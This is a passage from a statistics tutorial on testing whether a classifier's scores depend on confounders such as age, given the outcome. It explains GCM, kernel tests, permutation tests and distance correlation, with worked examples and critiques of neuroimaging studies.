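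The remedy here is to treat age as three categories and subtract each category's mean. This works when there are only a few groups. With 400 people aged 30 to 80, there are only about eight people at each age, so the analyst has to estimate a smooth curve instead.

### Flexible curves and the Generalised Covariance Measure

Shah and Peters proposed a test that allows any regression method for the two predictions, for example a spline or a penalised regression with many terms. They call it the Generalised Covariance Measure, or GCM. To test R ⊥ A | Y:

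1. Fit a curve that predicts R from Y, and compute each case's residual e.
2. Fit a curve that predicts A from Y, and compute each case's residual u.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each case to get q = e × u.
4. Compute T = √n × mean(q) / SD(q), where SD is the standard deviation, and reject if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the null hypothesis is true and the curves are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. To test R ⊥ Y | A, the analyst predicts R and Y from A instead.

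GCM differs from a partial correlation in its denominator as well as its choice of curve. A partial correlation divides by the product of the two residuals' standard deviations, while GCM divides by the standard deviation of the residuals' products. In the example of unequal spreads, the first is 5 and the second is √41 ≈ 6.4, and using the second returns the false-positive rate to 5% in large samples. Shah and Peters give a more severe example, in which a continuous conditioning variable multiplies the noise in both of the other variables. The variance of the products is then three times what the partial correlation test assumes, and by the same calculation as before, that test would reject about 26% of the time. Better curve-fitting would not help, because both true curves are flat.

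GCM can work with fairly inaccurate curves because, under the null hypothesis, the main bias in the covariance is the average product of the two curves' errors. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. Regressions that converge fairly slowly can satisfy this condition.

A fixed error in the curves becomes harmful as the sample grows. Suppose each curve is off by a tenth of a residual standard deviation, and the two errors always have the same sign. The bias in the mean product is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which shifts T by 0.01 × √n. The false-positive rate is about 6% with 1,000 cases, 17% with 10,000, and almost 90% with 100,000. Larger test sets therefore require more accurate curves.

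Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the curves to the same cases that enter the test, although they analyse the test's power with curves fitted on separate data. Prediction errors tend to be larger on new cases, so using separate data would typically worsen the control of false positives.

GCM also has a version for many variables at once, which is useful for testing a network's internal features. The analyst computes T for each feature and takes the largest absolute value. The analyst then finds the threshold by simulating normal variables with the same correlations as the products q for different features. This corrects for the number of features and accounts for the overlap among many of them.

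### Dependence that GCM cannot detect

GCM measures the *average* covariance between R and A given Y, so dependences of opposite sign among patients and controls can cancel, as the two gaps can in the average odds difference. When they do, neither GCM nor the partial correlation has useful power. Separate tests in patients and controls would easily detect the dependence.

The average covariance can also be zero because the relation is symmetric. For example, a classifier might give high scores to both the youngest and the oldest people with a given diagnosis. In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) simulated such a dependence, in which part of the noise in one variable was the square of the noise in the other. GCM almost never rejected the false null hypothesis.

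Transforming the variables can help. If R ⊥ A | Y holds, it also holds when A is replaced by any function of A, such as its square or an indicator that A is above 70. An analyst can therefore apply the many-variable version of GCM to several transformed copies of age and score. Shah and Peters allow this if the choice of transformations does not depend on the data.

### Kernel tests

A kernel test checks a very large family of transformations at once. It rests on an exact description of conditional independence, which He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, state in a convenient form. R ⊥ A | Y holds if and only if

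E[ w(Y) × (f(R) − E[f(R) | Y]) × (g(A) − E[g(A) | Y]) ] = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. E stands for the average, and E[f(R) | Y] for the average of f(R) among cases with the same Y. The two brackets are residuals after transforming the score and the age, and w gives more weight to some outcomes than to others. GCM uses a single choice, f(R) = R, g(A) = A and w(Y) = 1.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The most common one, the Gaussian kernel, is

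k(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)² / (2ℓ²)).

It is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

The kernel-based conditional independence test, or KCI, is easiest to follow when a kernel is used only for Y and R and A are left untransformed. Take the products q from the GCM recipe and compute

K = average over all pairs of cases i and j of k(Y_i, Y_j) × q_i × q_j.

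If the null hypothesis is true and the curves are right, the products vary randomly around zero and the pairs cancel out. If scores instead rise with age when symptoms are severe and fall with age when symptoms are mild, the products are mostly positive for people with severe symptoms and mostly negative for people with mild symptoms. Two people with similar severity then tend to have products of the same sign, so their pair adds to K. Pairs with very different severity would subtract from K, but the kernel gives them little weight. If the lengthscale is infinite, all pairs have equal weight and K measures only the square of the average product, which is why He and colleagues describe GCM as nearly a special case of the kernel test.

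The full version also uses kernels for R and A. Each case then has one residual for each function that the kernel can represent, instead of a single residual. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value of the statistic is zero only under conditional independence. Given enough data, the test can therefore detect any dependence, including the symmetric kind that GCM missed in the simulation by Pogodin and colleagues.

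Pogodin and colleagues compute the p-value with the wild bootstrap because K does not follow a normal distribution under the null hypothesis. In the simplified version, the analyst multiplies each q by +1 or −1 at random, recomputes K, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of recomputed values that exceed the original K. An older approximation, based on the gamma distribution, did not give them correct p-values.

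The lengthscale for Y has a large effect on power. He and colleagues simulated data in which the covariance between the two residuals followed a sine wave along Y, so that its average was zero. The standard kernel test often missed this dependence, while a version that chose the lengthscale for power on separate training data found it most of the time. A long lengthscale blends the positive and negative stretches of the wave, and a very short one leaves too few similar pairs. Earlier versions of the test often reused the lengthscale that best predicted R or A from Y, which will be too long if the average score changes slowly with severity while its relation to age changes quickly.

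### Why no test works for every distribution

All these methods assume something about how the scores and ages vary with Y. Shah and Peters proved that some assumption is unavoidable if the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for *every* continuous distribution in which R ⊥ A | Y holds, then its power is at most 5% against every distribution in which R ⊥ A | Y fails, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

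He and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Let Y be a continuous measurement and let D be its thirtieth decimal digit. Let R and A each be D plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In any dataset, R and A would have a correlation of about 0.89, and Y would appear unrelated to both. But R and A are related only through D, which is part of Y, so someone who knew Y to thirty decimal places would learn nothing more about A from R. R ⊥ A | Y therefore holds, but any practical test would reject it.

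The proof generalizes this example to any distribution in which R and A are dependent given Y. Suppose a test rejects for 80% of the samples from such a distribution. We can round each score to a finite number of digits and write those digits into Y, far beyond the decimal point. This changes Y too little to measure, so the test will still reject for about 80% of samples. But the exact value of Y now determines R, up to a little noise unrelated to A, so age adds no information about R. The null hypothesis is therefore true for the altered distribution, and the test's false-positive rate is about 80%. A test that avoids such false positives for every possible distribution must also lose its power.

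The theorem does not apply to tests of plain independence, where a permutation test controls false positives for any distribution. It also does not apply when the conditioning variable has only a few values, because the analyst can test within each value. It therefore doesn't affect a test of R ⊥ A | Y where Y is a diagnosis, but it does affect a test of R ⊥ Y | A where A is age measured continuously. Recording age in whole years formally avoids the theorem, but with eight people at each age, the analyst still has to assume that 61-year-olds resemble 62-year-olds.

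An analyst can reasonably make that assumption, since no one expects a disease to depend on tiny differences in a person's age. The assumption is unnecessary if the analyst knows the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable, such as the distribution of age at each level of severity. The conditional permutation test in the next section relies on an estimate of that distribution.

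### How regression errors cause false positives

Kernel tests nevertheless have a reputation for rejecting true null hypotheses too often, even with smooth, ordinary data. He et al. argue that the impossibility theorem does not explain this, because it depends on an artificial construction. They proved that if the analyst knew the true averages of the transformed scores and ages at each value of Y, a kernel test could keep its false-positive rate below 5% at any sample size and still detect any fixed dependence given enough data. The excess false positives must then come from estimating those averages.

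The mechanism is the one that spoils the partial Spearman correlation. Let d_R(y) and d_A(y) now be the errors of the two fitted curves. When R ⊥ A | Y holds, the simplified statistic K does not average to zero but to

average over pairs of k(Y_i, Y_j) × d_R(Y_i) d_A(Y_i) × d_R(Y_j) d_A(Y_j).

Fitted curves are usually too high over one stretch of Y and too low over another. Two cases with similar Y therefore tend to have similar errors, and their pair adds a positive amount to K. This upward bias looks like a dependence between score and age. The rejection threshold for K shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the bias shrinks only if the curves improve. If the curves stay fixed while the test set grows, a false rejection becomes almost certain.

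He and colleagues tested this with a conditioning variable that had three components. In their first scenario, the averages of both variables depended on the same component, so the two curves tended to err in the same places. In the second, each average depended on a different component. They fitted the curves on 200 training cases, tested on another 200 at a nominal rate of 0.05, and repeated this 100 times.

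| Scenario | False-positive rate | Share of real dependences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both averages depend on the same component | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Each average depends on a different component | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With 100 repetitions, these rates are uncertain by about 0.03 or 0.04, so 0.21 is clearly too high and 0.10 probably is. The perfect detection rate in the first scenario is weaker evidence of the test's power than it seems, because the same errors that cause false positives also push the test towards rejecting when the dependence is real.

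A separate experiment used a single conditioning variable and varying amounts of training data. The false-positive rate rose sharply for some lengthscales with 200 training cases, but stayed under control for all of them with 1,000. When the curves are poor, choosing the lengthscale for power can raise the false-positive rate further, because the search tends to settle on the lengthscales at which the curve errors look most like a real dependence. Keeping separate data for the final test does not prevent this, since both stages use the same faulty curves. In the scenario with a shared component, however, choosing the kernel for power slightly lowered the false-positive rate, probably because the search selected a kernel that ignored the two irrelevant components.

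He and colleagues also tested whether one region of a face, such as the eyes, helps to predict a person's age from a photograph when the rest of the picture is available. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 0.05, which suggests that no single region was essential. When they trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. The photographs had not changed, so the lower p-values came from the weaker network.

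### A partial remedy

Pogodin and colleagues developed a variant called SplitKCI that makes the errors less alike. It takes one of the two regressions, such as the regression of score on outcome, splits its training data in half, and fits a curve to each half. When the statistic compares two cases, it uses one curve for the first case and the other for the second. The random errors of the two curves are unrelated, so their products tend to cancel. Each curve is less accurate because it has half the data, but the mathematical bounds that Pogodin and colleagues derived suggest the gain outweighs the loss. They warn that the bounds are probably loose, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

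Their second measure is to use extra data for the other regression. In a confounder test, this could be the regression of age on the outcome, which does not involve the scores. It can include the classifier's training cases if they come from the same population as the test cases. The regression of score on outcome should not include them, because a classifier's scores are usually more accurate on cases it was trained on than on new ones.

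In simulations with 100 test cases and between 100 and 1,000 training cases, SplitKCI produced fewer false positives than the standard kernel test but missed slightly more real dependences. In the simulation with squared noise, its false-positive rate fell to the nominal 5% only when the training data for both regressions grew. With 40 conditioning variables, none of the tests got down to 5%, although the kernel tests came much closer than GCM. An analyst who wants to hold a diagnosis, a recruitment site and several clinical measurements fixed should therefore be wary of a small p-value from any of these tests.

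Pogodin and colleagues also checked their test on real car insurance data, using a procedure from earlier work. The data recorded prices, the risk of the drivers in each area, and whether most residents belonged to an ethnic minority. The researchers divided the risk values into 20 groups and shuffled the prices within each group, which removed any link between price and ethnic makeup beyond what the risk group explained. Both kernel tests then rejected about 5% of the time, as they should. On the unshuffled data, both kernel tests and GCM rejected conditional independence in all four US states.

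An analyst can check a test of R ⊥ Y | A for a classifier in the same way, by dividing the test cases into narrow age bands, shuffling the scores within each band, and running the test on many shuffled copies. If the test rejects much more than 5% of the copies, the curves are too crude for that sample size. A rate near 5% is weaker evidence that the curves are adequate, because shuffling also flattens any trend of the scores with age inside a band, so the original data may be harder to fit than the copies.

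## Shuffling the confounder while keeping its link to the outcome

The first section's permutation test rejected independence for a classifier that ignores age, because shuffling the ages freely also broke their link with disease. To test R ⊥ A | Y, the analyst needs shuffled copies of the data in which patients are still older than controls by about as much as in the original data. If the outcome is a diagnosis, shuffling ages separately among patients and controls is enough. If the outcome is a continuous measure such as symptom severity, almost no two people share a value, so the analyst has to shuffle ages among people with similar severity or model how age varies with severity.

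### Shuffling within each diagnosis

For a categorical outcome, the test needs only a small change to the earlier recipe:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data. Here it is again the gap between older and younger people in their share of high scores.
2. Shuffle the ages among the patients and, separately, among the controls. Leave the scores and diagnoses where they are, and compute the statistic again.
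3. Repeat step 2 many times and compute p as before, counting the real data as one of the shuffles.

The two classifiers from the first section both give a high score to 210 of the 300 patients and 90 of the 300 controls. Since 80% of patients and 20% of controls are older, shuffling age separately among patients and controls leaves an average of 168 older patients and 18 older controls with high scores. On average, then, 186 of the 300 older people and 114 of the 300 younger people have high scores, a gap of 24 percentage points. The table shows the result for each way of shuffling, with 999 shuffles.

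| Classifier | Real gap | Gaps after free shuffling | p | Gaps after shuffling within diagnosis | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-blind | 24 points | 0 ± 4 | 0.001 | 24 ± 3 | about 0.54 |
| Age-only | 67 points | 0 ± 4 | 0.001 | 24 ± 3 | 0.001 |

Free shuffling rejects for both classifiers, while shuffling within each diagnosis rejects only for the one that uses age.

The second method is exact, meaning its false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, whatever the sample size or the shape of the distributions. If R ⊥ A | Y, score and age are independent among patients and among controls, so within each group every pairing of ages with scores is equally likely, including the real one. The real statistic is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled ones. Free shuffling lacks this property because it also produces arrangements in which the controls are as old as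 the patients, and those are far less likely than the real one even when the null hypothesis is true.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this method a local permutation test. The guarantee against false positives holds for any statistic, but power depends on the one chosen. The overall gap would miss a classifier whose scores rise with age among patients and fall by the same amount among controls. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, avoid this by computing the covariance of score and age within each group and averaging the absolute values, so that opposite effects can't cancel.

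### Bands and pairs for a continuous outcome

When Y is a severity rating from 0 to 100, shuffling ages within bands of Y no longer gives an exact test. In a band from 40 to 60, people near 60 may be older and have higher scores than people near 40, even if age and score are unrelated among people with exactly the same severity. Shuffling removes this association from the copies but not from the real data, so the test can reject a true null hypothesis.

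Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the null hypothesis is true, the false-positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most

4 × the sum over bands of (m − 1) × d_R × d_A,

where m is the number of people in the band. The term d_R measures how much the distribution of scores differs between two severities in the same band, and d_A does the same for ages. Both use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Because the two distances are multiplied, a band does no harm if either the scores or the ages hardly change across it.

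For example, take 1,000 people spread evenly over the scale, and suppose a difference of 10 points in severity changes each distribution by 0.2, with smaller differences changing it proportionally less. Ten bands of 100 people give a limit of about 158, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the analyst instead sorts people by severity and pairs neighbours, the two people in each pair differ by 0.1 points. The limit is then 4 × 500 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.008, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of at most 5.8%.

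One simple test on such pairs counts each one as +1 if the older person has the higher score and −1 if the younger one does. The analyst adds up these values, then repeatedly swaps the ages within randomly chosen pairs to see what totals chance would produce.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021), an earlier paper with the same main title, describes a tradeoff in choosing the width of the bands. Small bands are needed to control false positives, but the test loses power when each band contains few people. Newer results by Chen and colleagues show that if the distributions change smoothly with the conditioning variable, even a test that uses pairs loses only a limited amount of power compared with the best possible test. Pairing also works for R ⊥ Y | A, where the analyst pairs people of similar age and swaps their diagnoses. It gets harder with several conditioning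 variables, because close neighbours become rare.

### The conditional permutation test

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, allow ages to move between people with very different severity, but make unlikely moves rare. For this they need a model of the distribution of age at each severity. Write q(a | y) for the probability, or probability density, that the model gives to age a at severity y. The test draws each rearrangement of the ages with a probability proportional to

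q(age now held by person 1 | severity of person 1) × … × q(age now held by person n | severity of person n).

If severe symptoms usually go with old age, rearrangements that give old ages to people with severe symptoms are then common. If the null hypothesis is true and the model is right, the real arrangement comes from the same distribution as the shuffled copies, because the scores add no information about who has which age beyond what the symptoms give. The real statistic can again take any rank among the copies, so the usual p-value is valid.

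Spisak adapted this method to test trained models. The partial confounder test, with R ⊥ A | Y as its null hypothesis, works as follows:

1. Fit a model of A given Y. For a numerical confounder such as age, Spisak uses an additive model, which fits a smooth curve μ(y) for the expected age at each severity. The ages are then assumed to be normally distributed around the curve with standard deviation σ. For a categorical confounder such as imaging centre, Spisak uses multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each category.
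2. Divide the test cases into random pairs.
3. For each pair, decide at random whether to swap the two ages. The odds of a swap are the likelihood of the two ages after the swap divided by their likelihood before it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new pairs, 50 times by default. The result is one shuffled copy of the ages.
5. Make many copies, 1,000 by default. Compute R² between the scores and the real ages, and between the scores and each copy. R² is the share of variance that one variable explains in the other, which for two numerical variables is the squared correlation.
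6. Compute p as the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as the real one. Spisak's formula does not add the ones from the first section's recipe, but an analyst who codes the test should.

### The odds of a swap

For a normal model, the odds in step 3 reduce to a short formula. Let persons i and j have ages a_i and a_j and expected ages μ_i and μ_j. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of age a for person i is −(a − μ_i)² / (2σ²). The log odds of a swap are the two log-likelihoods after it minus the two before it:

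[(a_i − μ_i)² + (a_j − μ_j)² − (a_j − μ_i)² − (a_i − μ_j)²] / (2σ²).

When the squares are multiplied out, every squared term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. The products that remain are −2a_iμ_i − 2a_jμ_j + 2a_jμ_i + 2a_iμ_j, which equals −2(a_i − a_j)(μ_i − μ_j). Therefore

log odds of a swap = −(a_i − a_j)(μ_i − μ_j) / σ².

Suppose one person is 70 and has an expected age of 65, another is 50 and has an expected age of 55, and σ is 10. The log odds of a swap are −(20 × 10) / 100 = −2, so the odds are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the probability is 0.135 / 1.135 ≈ 0.12. If they swap and a later step pairs them again, the log odds are +2 and they swap back with probability 0.88. In a chain with only these two people, the age of 70 would belong to the person with the higher expected age 88% of the time, which matches the probability under the model.

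If two people have the same severity, their expected ages are equal, so the log odds of a swap are 0 and they swap ages half the time. Shuffling within a diagnosis consists only of such swaps, so it needs no model.

For a categorical confounder, the analyst uses the four estimated probabilities directly. Suppose the confounder is sex and, based on severity, the model gives a man a 70% chance of being male and a woman a 40% chance of being male. The odds of swapping their sex labels are (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.29, a probability of about 22%.

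Because the first copies in a chain of swaps resemble the real data, Berrett and colleagues run the chain from the real data to an intermediate arrangement, then start a separate chain from there for each copy. The real data and the copies are then all the same number of steps from the intermediate arrangement, so under the null hypothesis nothing distinguishes the real data from the copies. Too few steps would make the copies too similar to the real ages and reduce power, but would not cause false positives. In a simulation, the chain stabilized within about 50 to 100 steps, though a stronger link between the confounder and the outcome could slow it.

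### What has to be right, and what does not

The odds of a swap don't depend on the scores, so the test requires no assumption about how R depends on Y or A. This suits classifiers, whose scores often cluster near 0 and 1. A partial correlation or GCM, by contrast, needs a good prediction of the score as well as the age. The analyst needs only three columns of numbers from the test cases and doesn't have to retrain the classifier, which the label-shuffling tests in a later section require.

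In return, the test needs a good model of A given Y. The impossibility theorem in the previous section shows that some such assumption is unavoidable for a continuous outcome. Berrett and colleagues prove that an error in the model can raise the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of the whole list of ages. If σ is 10 years and each expected age is wrong by just 0.1 years, a standard inequality guarantees only that the rate rises by no more than 10 percentage points with 400 test cases. This is the worst case over all possible statistics, and the increase should usually be much smaller for a plain correlation.

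The theorem assumes that the model is fitted to separate data. Berrett and colleagues suggest using a large extra sample without the hard-to-obtain variable. In a confounder test that variable is the score, so the extra sample could be people with a known age and severity whom the classifier never scored, or the classifier's training cases if they come from the same population. For the guarantee to be useful in practice, the extra sample should be much larger than the number of test cases times the number of parameters in the model.

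In their simulations with 50 test cases and 20 conditioning variables, the false-positive rate was already close to 5% once the extra sample was larger than the test sample. When they fitted the model to the test cases themselves, which the theorem does not cover, the test rejected somewhat too rarely in small samples. Fitting a straight line to a curved relation did more harm, and the false-positive rate rose with the curvature.

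They also compared their test with the conditional randomisation test, an older method by Candès and colleagues that draws new ages from the model instead of rearranging the real ones. The older test had slightly more power, but it often produced many more false positives when the model was wrong, probably because rearranging the real ages at least preserves their overall distribution.

Spisak's additive model allows for a curved relationship between age and severity. It controlled false positives in the previous section's simulation, where the linear version of the test rejected up to 99% of true null hypotheses. It still assumes that ages are normally distributed with the same σ at every severity. If ages vary by 5 years among people with mild symptoms and by 15 among people with severe ones, the swap probabilities will be wrong. When the outcome is a diagnosis, shuffling within each class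 avoids both assumptions, so the test remains valid with I-shaped or lopsided age distributions and unequal spreads.

### Reversing the roles

The full confounder test has the null hypothesis R ⊥ Y | A. It follows the same steps with the outcome and the confounder swapped. The analyst models the outcome given age, shuffles the outcomes, and computes R² between the scores and each shuffled copy.

If the outcome is a diagnosis, the model is a logistic regression on age. If it gives a 70-year-old patient an 80% chance of disease and a 50-year-old control a 20% chance, the odds of exchanging their diagnoses are (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8) = 1/16, or a probability of about 6%.

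An ordinary logistic regression models the log odds of disease as a straight line in age, so the curvature problem can return. In the previous section's example of a rare disease of old age, 5%, 5% and 65% of the three age groups were patients. Logistic regression on the age group, numbered 1 to 3, estimates about 1%, 12% and 61%. The scores reflected only age, and 93 patients had high scores. The shuffled copies would average about 88.5 such patients, with a standard deviation of about 4. With 600 people the difference is about one standard deviation, but with 6,000 people and the same proportions it would exceed three, and the test would wrongly indicate that the scores contain information beyond age. Adding curved terms for age to the regression, or exchanging diagnoses only between people of nearly the same age, would prevent this.

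Spisak's Python package mlconfound contains both tests. The user supplies the outcomes, the predictions and the confounder, and marks which of them are categorical. Predicted probabilities count as numerical even when the outcome is a diagnosis. For numerical variables, the package uses the additive model by default but can fit a straight line instead. It returns the p-value with a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of shuffles. It also returns the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of R² across the shuffled copies. If p is exactly 0 with 1,000 copies, the analyst should report 1/1,001.

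### False positives and power in simulations

Spisak tested the method on simulated data in which the score was a weighted sum of the outcome, the confounder and noise. Setting the confounder's weight to zero made the null hypothesis true. The false-positive rate then stayed within chance variation of 5%, with both straight and S-shaped relations and with moderately non-normal noise. It rose too high only when the noise was extremely non-normal, with a skewness of −6 and a kurtosis of 42 (both are 0 for a normal distribution).

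Spisak's 2021 preprint gives the results for each setting. The table shows how often the partial confounder test detected a true effect in normal, linear data. Each range covers 16 combinations of how strongly the outcome was linked to the confounder and to the score, with 100 simulated datasets per combination.

| Variance in the score due to the confounder | 50 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
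|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% | 7–44% | 17–54% | 84–100% | 94–100% |
| About 12% | 38–84% | 75–98% | 100% | 100% |
| About 25% | 82–99% | 96–100% | 100% | 100% |

A non-significant result from 100 test cases is weak evidence that the classifier does not rely on the confounder, since the test misses a 4% contribution at least about half the time. In the small samples, power tended to be lowest when the score followed the outcome most closely. False positives were also rarest in those cases, at 0 or 1 in 100 in several settings, so the test is conservative for accurate models.

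Although the test protects against nonlinear relations, it had practically the same power as Pearson's partial correlation in these simulations, where the data were normal and the relations linear.

### Brain scans, intelligence and autism

Spisak then applied the partial confounder test to two models that make predictions from brain connectivity, the correlations between activity in different brain regions. The first predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 999 people from the Human Connectome Project. Its possible confounders were age group and acquisition batch, the phase of the project in which a person was scanned. The second used data from many imaging centres to predict autism in 866 people, 402 of whom had the diagnosis. Its possible confounders were the imaging centre and how much people moved in the scanner.

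Spisak trained each model on unadjusted features, on residualised features and on features adjusted with COMBAT, a standard method for removing differences between batches or centres. The table gives R² between the prediction and the confounder, followed by the p-value of the partial confounder test.

| Outcome and confounder | Unadjusted | Residualised | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, acquisition batch | 0.071, p < 0.0001 | 0.000, p = 1.0 | 0.013, p = 0.65 |
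| Intelligence, age group | 0.034, p < 0.0001 | 0.000, p = 0.95 | 0.005, p = 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | 0.169, p < 0.0001 | 0.004, p = 1.0 | 0.050, p = 0.009 |
| Autism, head motion | 0.111, p < 0.0001 | 0.002, p = 0.51 | 0.002, p = 0.59 |

Without adjustment, the test rejected R ⊥ A | Y for all four confounders. The autism model's scores were more closely related to the imaging centre (R² = 0.169) than to the diagnosis (0.126). Spisak warns that such a model might classify everyone from a particular centre as not autistic. The batch effect in the intelligence model was less expected, since few researchers had discussed it. One explanation Spisak offers is that the project became better known over time and attracted different volunteers.

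COMBAT, a widely used method, reduced the centre effect in the autism model but did not remove it (p = 0.009). The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75, so a researcher who checked only the accuracy would have missed the remaining effect. Adjusting for head motion slightly lowered the AUC, to 0.69 with residualisation and 0.70 with COMBAT. In the preprint, Spisak also ran the full confounder test, which gave p < 0.0001 for every unadjusted and every COMBAT-adjusted model, so all of these models contained some information about the outcome beyond the confounder.

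### Why a p-value of 1.0 is a warning

Spisak concludes that residualisation worked well, including for the imaging centre, where COMBAT had failed. The p-values of 1.0 are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

R² ignores the sign of a correlation, so the test rejects only if the score and confounder are more strongly related than the outcome alone would make them. R² gives a two-tailed test only if the expected correlation is zero, though Spisak describes the test as two-tailed. If the outcome is related to both the score and the confounder, the shuffled copies have an R² above zero, and a score unrelated to the confounder overall has a lower R² than the copies.

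Linear residualisation produces this situation. As the second section explained, it removes a feature's whole association with age, including the part that runs through the outcome, which leaves a negative association once the outcome is fixed. With that section's values of β = 0.4 and γ = 0.6 and no direct effect of age, a residualised feature has a correlation of 0 with age, while its correlation with the shuffled copies averages about 0.16. With 1,000 cases, the real value is about six standard deviations below that average. R² is therefore larger in practically every copy than in the real data, and p is 1.0 even though R ⊥ A | Y is clearly false.

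The autism data probably contain a small effect of this kind. Residualising on the imaging centre gives every centre nearly the same average score, but the centres differed in their share of autistic participants. Where that share was high, people with a given diagnosis must therefore tend to get lower scores than people with the same diagnosis elsewhere. The effect can't be large, because centre and diagnosis were only weakly related (R² = 0.019), but a p-value of 1.0 is no evidence that it is absent.

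For a numerical confounder, the remedy is to use the signed correlation instead of R², compute a p-value for each direction, and double the smaller one. For a categorical confounder, the analyst can compare the real R² with the percentiles that mlconfound returns. A real R² below the 5th percentile suggests that the adjustment removed too much.

### Sleep and brain scans in the UK Biobank

Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, used both tests on a much larger sample. They took 4,677 measurements from the brain scans of 28,088 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and tried to predict seven self-reported traits: insomnia symptoms, sleep duration, ease of getting up, being a morning or evening person, napping, daytime sleepiness and snoring. For most traits, they compared only people with opposite answers, such as "never/rarely"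 and "usually".

The models predicted poorly, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.50 to 0.59. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy in the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5. Age and sex are both clearly detectable in brain scans, and several traits were related to them. For example, the average age of people who found it hard to get up differed by 0.58 standard deviations from that of people who found it very easy. Raimondo and colleagues therefore tested whether age and sex could account for the little the models had learned, using 1,000 shuffles and 50 steps per shuffle.

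They report that the best models were all "partially driven by age and sex" (p < 0.001), except those that predicted whether someone was a morning or evening person, for which they found no evidence of partial confounding (p > 0.05). They also report that none of the models were "fully driven" by age and sex (p ≤ 0.001).

The phrase "partially driven", from the package's documentation, overstates the test result. A rejection means the predictions varied with age or sex among people who gave the same answer about their sleep. The exception for morning and evening people is more informative than most non-significant results, because even the 30% of the data held out for testing contained nearly 2,900 of them. In Spisak's simulations, 1,000 cases were enough to detect a 4% contribution almost every time. A test based on R² could still have missed an effect in the opposite direction to the one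 expected.

A "not fully driven" result is easier to misread. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* used the same two tests with skull volume as the confounder. It takes such a result to imply that the brain features "still hold significant predictive strengths".

In *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, "significant" can only mean statistically significant, because the p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the amount of information. In a sample as large as the UK Biobank's, even a little information beyond age and sex is enough to produce a tiny p-value.

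Raimondo and colleagues measured the amount separately by training the same kinds of models on age and sex alone. For most traits, these models did about as well as the ones that used brain scans. The models that used brain scans did better for sleep duration, but worse for ease of getting up and for napping. Despite the small p-values from the full confounder test, Raimondo and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence that brain measurements can predict sleep traits independently of age and sex.

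## Distance correlation tests on predictions and features

Spisak's tests use R², so they would miss a classifier that gives high scores to both the youngest and the oldest patients. They also take a single score, so an analyst can't use them to test all of a network's internal values at once. Distance correlation has neither limitation. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced this measure, which is calculated from the distances between pairs of cases.

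### From pairwise distances to a correlation

To measure the dependence between score and age:

1. Compute the age difference between every two people, ignoring its sign, and arrange the results in an n × n table. Do the same for the scores.
2. Centre each table. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Every row and column now averages zero.
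3. Multiply each entry of the age table by the matching entry of the score table, and average the n² products. The result is the squared distance covariance, dCov².
4. Divide by √(dVar²(R) × dVar²(A)), where dVar² is the average squared entry of a centred table. The result is the squared distance correlation, dCor², which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose three patients aged 50, 60 and 70 have scores of 1, 0 and 1. Their ages are −1, 0 and 1 in decades from 60, and the Pearson correlation between age and score is 0. The table of pairwise age distances has row means of 1, 2/3 and 1 and an overall mean of 8/9. The patients aged 50 and 70 are two decades apart, so their centred age distance is 2 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = 8/9.

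| Pair | Entries in table | Age distance | Score distance | Centred age distance | Centred score distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 60 and 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4/9 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 70 and 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 50 and 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 60 and 70 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 50 and 70 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8/9 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

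The nine products add up to 72/81, so their average, dCov², is 8/81. The average squared entries are 40/81 for age and 16/81 for the score, which gives dCor² = 8/√(40 × 16) = 1/√10, or about 0.32. Some papers report the square root instead, which is about 0.56 here.

If step 1 used squared distances, the answer would be 0, because the distance correlation of two numerical variables would then equal the absolute value of their Pearson correlation. Székely and colleagues show that the method works with distances raised to any power between 0 and 2, but not with 2 itself.

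### The permutation test and its cost

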